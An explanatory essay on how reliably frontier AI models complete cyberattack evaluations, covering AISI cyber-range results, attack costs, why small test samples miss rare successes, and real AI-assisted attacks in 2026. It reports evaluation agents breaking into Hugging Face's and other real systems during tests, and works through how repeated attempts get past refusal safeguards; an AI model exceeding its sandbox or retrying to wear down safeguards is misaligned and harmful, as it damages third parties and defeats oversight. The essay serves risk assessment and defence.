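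A failed attempt can also change the odds of the next one. It may teach the attacker something useful, or it may set off an alarm and lead the defenders to block the attacker, which makes retrying harder. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that AI-driven attack software learns from its failures immediately, but its activity is noisy and easy to detect.

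### From three completions in ten to twelve in twelve

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability with short, self-contained tasks and with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an attack takes many steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

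Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% completion rate would require about 96% success on each step, and a 60% rate about 98%. A small gain in reliability on single steps can therefore double the success rate of a long attack. The seven failed runs completed about 18 steps on average, while we would expect about 12 if all steps were equally hard, so the later steps seem to be harder.

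Later models and versions did better, on this range and on others:

| Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first results | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later results | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
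| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The first GPT-5.5 figure comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the second from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are too few to measure small changes. Even Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six could be luck, since two models with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of real improvement.

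Mythos Preview was dependable on long self-contained tasks while it was still erratic on the ranges. It completed all six AISI tasks that take experts at least eight hours, and did so on every attempt. The model seems to have had many of the separate skills before it could reliably combine them into a complete attack.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar difference between occasional and dependable success in OpenAI's model. Astra completed nine of ten long scenarios at least once, but succeeded on 59% of attempts overall, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest category. On tasks that tested evasion, their success rates were nearly the same, at 51% for Sol and 52% for Astra.

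The Zero Energy results show no stage of rare success. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this network, unlike The Last Ones, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that AISI had expected the network to last much longer.

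AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not behave the same way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Even so, the change from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance. If there was a brittle stage in between, it occurred in versions that AISI did not test.

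### What a success costs

An unreliable attack ability is less of a threat if each attempt is expensive. *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) makes this objection to the April result and estimates that one Mythos Preview run on The Last Ones cost about $880. With three successes in ten, an attacker would need three or four runs per success, costing $2,900 to $3,500 in total. A human expert who took 14 hours would charge $1,750 to $2,625 and could be expected to succeed the first time.

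AISI's own estimate of 20 hours would raise the expert's bill to between $2,500 and $3,800, which removes most of the difference, and later models have removed the rest. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for completing Zero Energy, a much harder range, was $168, and the median run took 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Greater reliability lowers the cost of a success because the attacker pays for fewer failures, but these models' individual runs were also cheaper than Bowley's estimate.

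### Abilities that a test can miss

If a model completes a certain attack on 5% of attempts, evaluators who run it ten times will see no successes about 60% of the time. They would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, about as many as an attacker would need. A handful of failed runs is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

The ability may also appear only under conditions that the evaluators did not try. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports experiments in which AISI and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual and a tool for keeping track of long runs. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

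With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of AISI's six longest self-contained tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth. Anyone who saw only the limited test might have called the model unreliable on that task, when it just needed more tokens.

AISI also gives a hypothetical case of a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. An attacker could instead split the 50 million tokens into 25 short attempts. If those were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 72%, compared with 30% for a single long attempt. But if the task can't be done in 2 million tokens, no number of short attempts will work. Evaluators therefore need to try both longer runs and repeated runs.

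Prompts and tools matter for the same reason. *The Offensive Frontier*, a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that testing a model alone understates the risk, because an attacker will use it with software that gives it tools and some freedom to act. A model may also refuse a task it can do. AISI therefore switches off safeguards to measure ability, so its results show what a model could do without them, not what an ordinary user could get from it.

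Retries also make safeguards less reliable, because a safeguard has to hold on every attempt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, 34 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and a request that gets through does not guarantee a successful attack. OpenAI also monitors activity across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so failed attempts can make later ones harder. This monitoring may protect against retries better than a slightly higher refusal rate would.

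### One success or dependable success

OpenAI's safety framework sets a threshold called Critical for the most dangerous cyber abilities. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

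Both conditions describe what a model can do without specifying a success rate. The first requires success against many systems, but a model that succeeded only once against each, after many failures, could still qualify. One complete attack could arguably meet the second. Omitting a success rate is sensible when an attacker loses little by failing, but evaluators could disagree about how many attempts to make before deciding that a model falls short.

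OpenAI acted before it had established that its model Astra met the threshold for a Critical rating. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that rating. It tightened security and paused whatever internal work on Astra did not yet meet the new requirements. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Much of the evidence consisted of successful attacks found in expert-led tests, which show that a model can carry out an attack but not how often it succeeds.

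The external evidence was more mixed. Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed were not enough to successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI later said that its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating. The two organizations used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. People could therefore agree on the success rates and still disagree about whether a model meets a threshold that depends on this word.

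An 80% success rate is more useful for tracking progress, and AISI uses that threshold to estimate the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. But the tasks a model completes 5% of the time are generally longer than those it completes 80% of the time, so the trend does not show the limit of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

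### Attacks outside the laboratory

According to Booz Allen, Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that AI had conducted a large espionage campaign almost entirely by itself. That was about half a year before any model completed The Last Ones. An attacker doesn't need a model that can finish a 32-step attack unaided, because people can choose the targets and step in the few times the model gets stuck.

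Some harm has come from testing itself. In July 2026, agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies (OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic) reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic methods.

On November 24, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organizations in several sectors. The attackers combined freely available software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks differed from earlier ones in speed, cost and persistence, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

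That fits the retry calculation well. Software that searches thoroughly and without stopping can find one forgotten password among many well-protected accounts, even if most of its attempts fail. It also means the rise is not evidence that criminals have the abilities measured on Zero Energy. The attacks of autumn 2026 mostly involved different systems and much easier targets than the best models' results did.

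AI is also speeding up the discovery of software flaws, which helps defenders as well as attackers. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in October 2026. Failures matter little in this task too, because a researcher can check whether a suspected flaw is real and discard the false alarms.

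Martin also reported on November 3 that experts had not yet seen exploitation of flaws rise in line with their discovery. This is compatible with the NCSC's announcement three weeks later, since the attacks it described used familiar weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones.

### Brittleness as a warning period

More hopefully, if models succeed rarely before they succeed dependably, evaluators can spot the first successes and defenders can prepare. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Software makers also issued patches at record rates after June 2026, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months.

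The dates show how long such warnings have lasted:

| Early sign | Later development | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| First success on AISI's expert-level tasks, April 2025 or later | 73% success, April 2026 | At most a year |
| First completions of The Last Ones, April 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts succeed, May 2026 | About a month |
| First completions of The Last Ones, April 2026 | Every attempt at the harder Zero Energy succeeds, November 2026 | About seven months |
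| OpenAI cannot rule out a Critical rating, August 7, 2026 | OpenAI confirms the rating, September 1, 2026 | 25 days |
| Five Eyes warning, June 2026 | AI-assisted attacks begin to rise, September 2026 | About three months |

These intervals depend on when people ran tests and published results, so they are only a rough guide to when the abilities arrived. They still suggest defenders can expect months of warning, and sometimes only weeks. That is enough time to install updates or restrict access to a model, but probably not to replace old equipment across a hospital system or power network.

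AISI's results on Zero Energy, its hardest range, went from no successes to success on every completed run between one tested model and the next. Anyone who had waited for occasional successes on that range before preparing would have had no time. The longest useful warning came from an easier test. Abilities can also arrive at unpredictable points in training, and results can change greatly without a new model release, as they did with the improved version of Mythos Preview.

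Official forecasts did not make up for this. ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* summarizes an NCSC assessment that a fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattack was unlikely before 2027. Booz Allen considers the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 a complete autonomous intrusion. Whether it was "advanced" in the NCSC's sense is debatable, but if the forecast was right, it was probably only barely right.

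The main weakness of treating early brittleness as a warning is that the ability can already be dangerous while it is brittle. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, ten test runs have only about a 40% chance of revealing the ability, while an attacker who makes 60 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A persistent attacker may therefore be able to rely on the ability before a small evaluation is likely to detect it. Evaluators can improve their odds of seeing it first by making more attempts, allowing larger budgets and testing models before release, when outsiders cannot yet use them.
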